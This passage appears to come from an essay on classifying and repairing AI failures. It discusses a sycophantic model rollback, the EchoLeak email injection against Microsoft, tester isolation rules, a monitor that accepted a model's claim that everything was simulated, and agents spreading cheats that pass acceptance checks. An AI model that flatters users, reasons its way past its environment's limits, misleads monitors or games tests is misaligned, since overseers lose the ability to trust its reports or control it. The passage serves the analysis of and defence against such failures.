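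OpenAI's case needed both kinds of repair. Restoring the old model ended the immediate harm within days, before anyone fully understood the cause, but it didn't improve the next update. For that, OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests and decided that bad behavior could block a launch even when the metrics looked good. EchoLeak was Microsoft's to fix. The label "security" directs attention to Microsoft, while "misuse" directs it to the sender of the email, whom Microsoft can't control.

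The 2015 categories fit the response to the Claude incidents well, up to a point. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation, which is verification of the environment. It also asks them to confirm that the exercise has a solution, state what is in scope, and monitor each run live so that they can end it. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This in effect replaces an assumption about the environment (φ), which was useless once it was false, with a requirement on the model's behavior (ψ) that still applies if the model discovers a connection.

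None of this fixes a model that reasons its way past the evidence, and the four categories of 2015 don't clearly assign that job to anyone. Only classifying the failure as misalignment assigns it to the people who train the model. It can't simply be left to monitors either, because the same fault can also weaken them. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

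The shared record is the best place to intervene against the spreading cheats, and the person in charge of it may have trained none of the agents. Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings from honest agents reach the team before then. Giving agents a way to reverse an acceptance might also help, since a line reporting that an audit had reversed one cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. The operator of a single team could make all three changes without the new institutions that structural risks often require.
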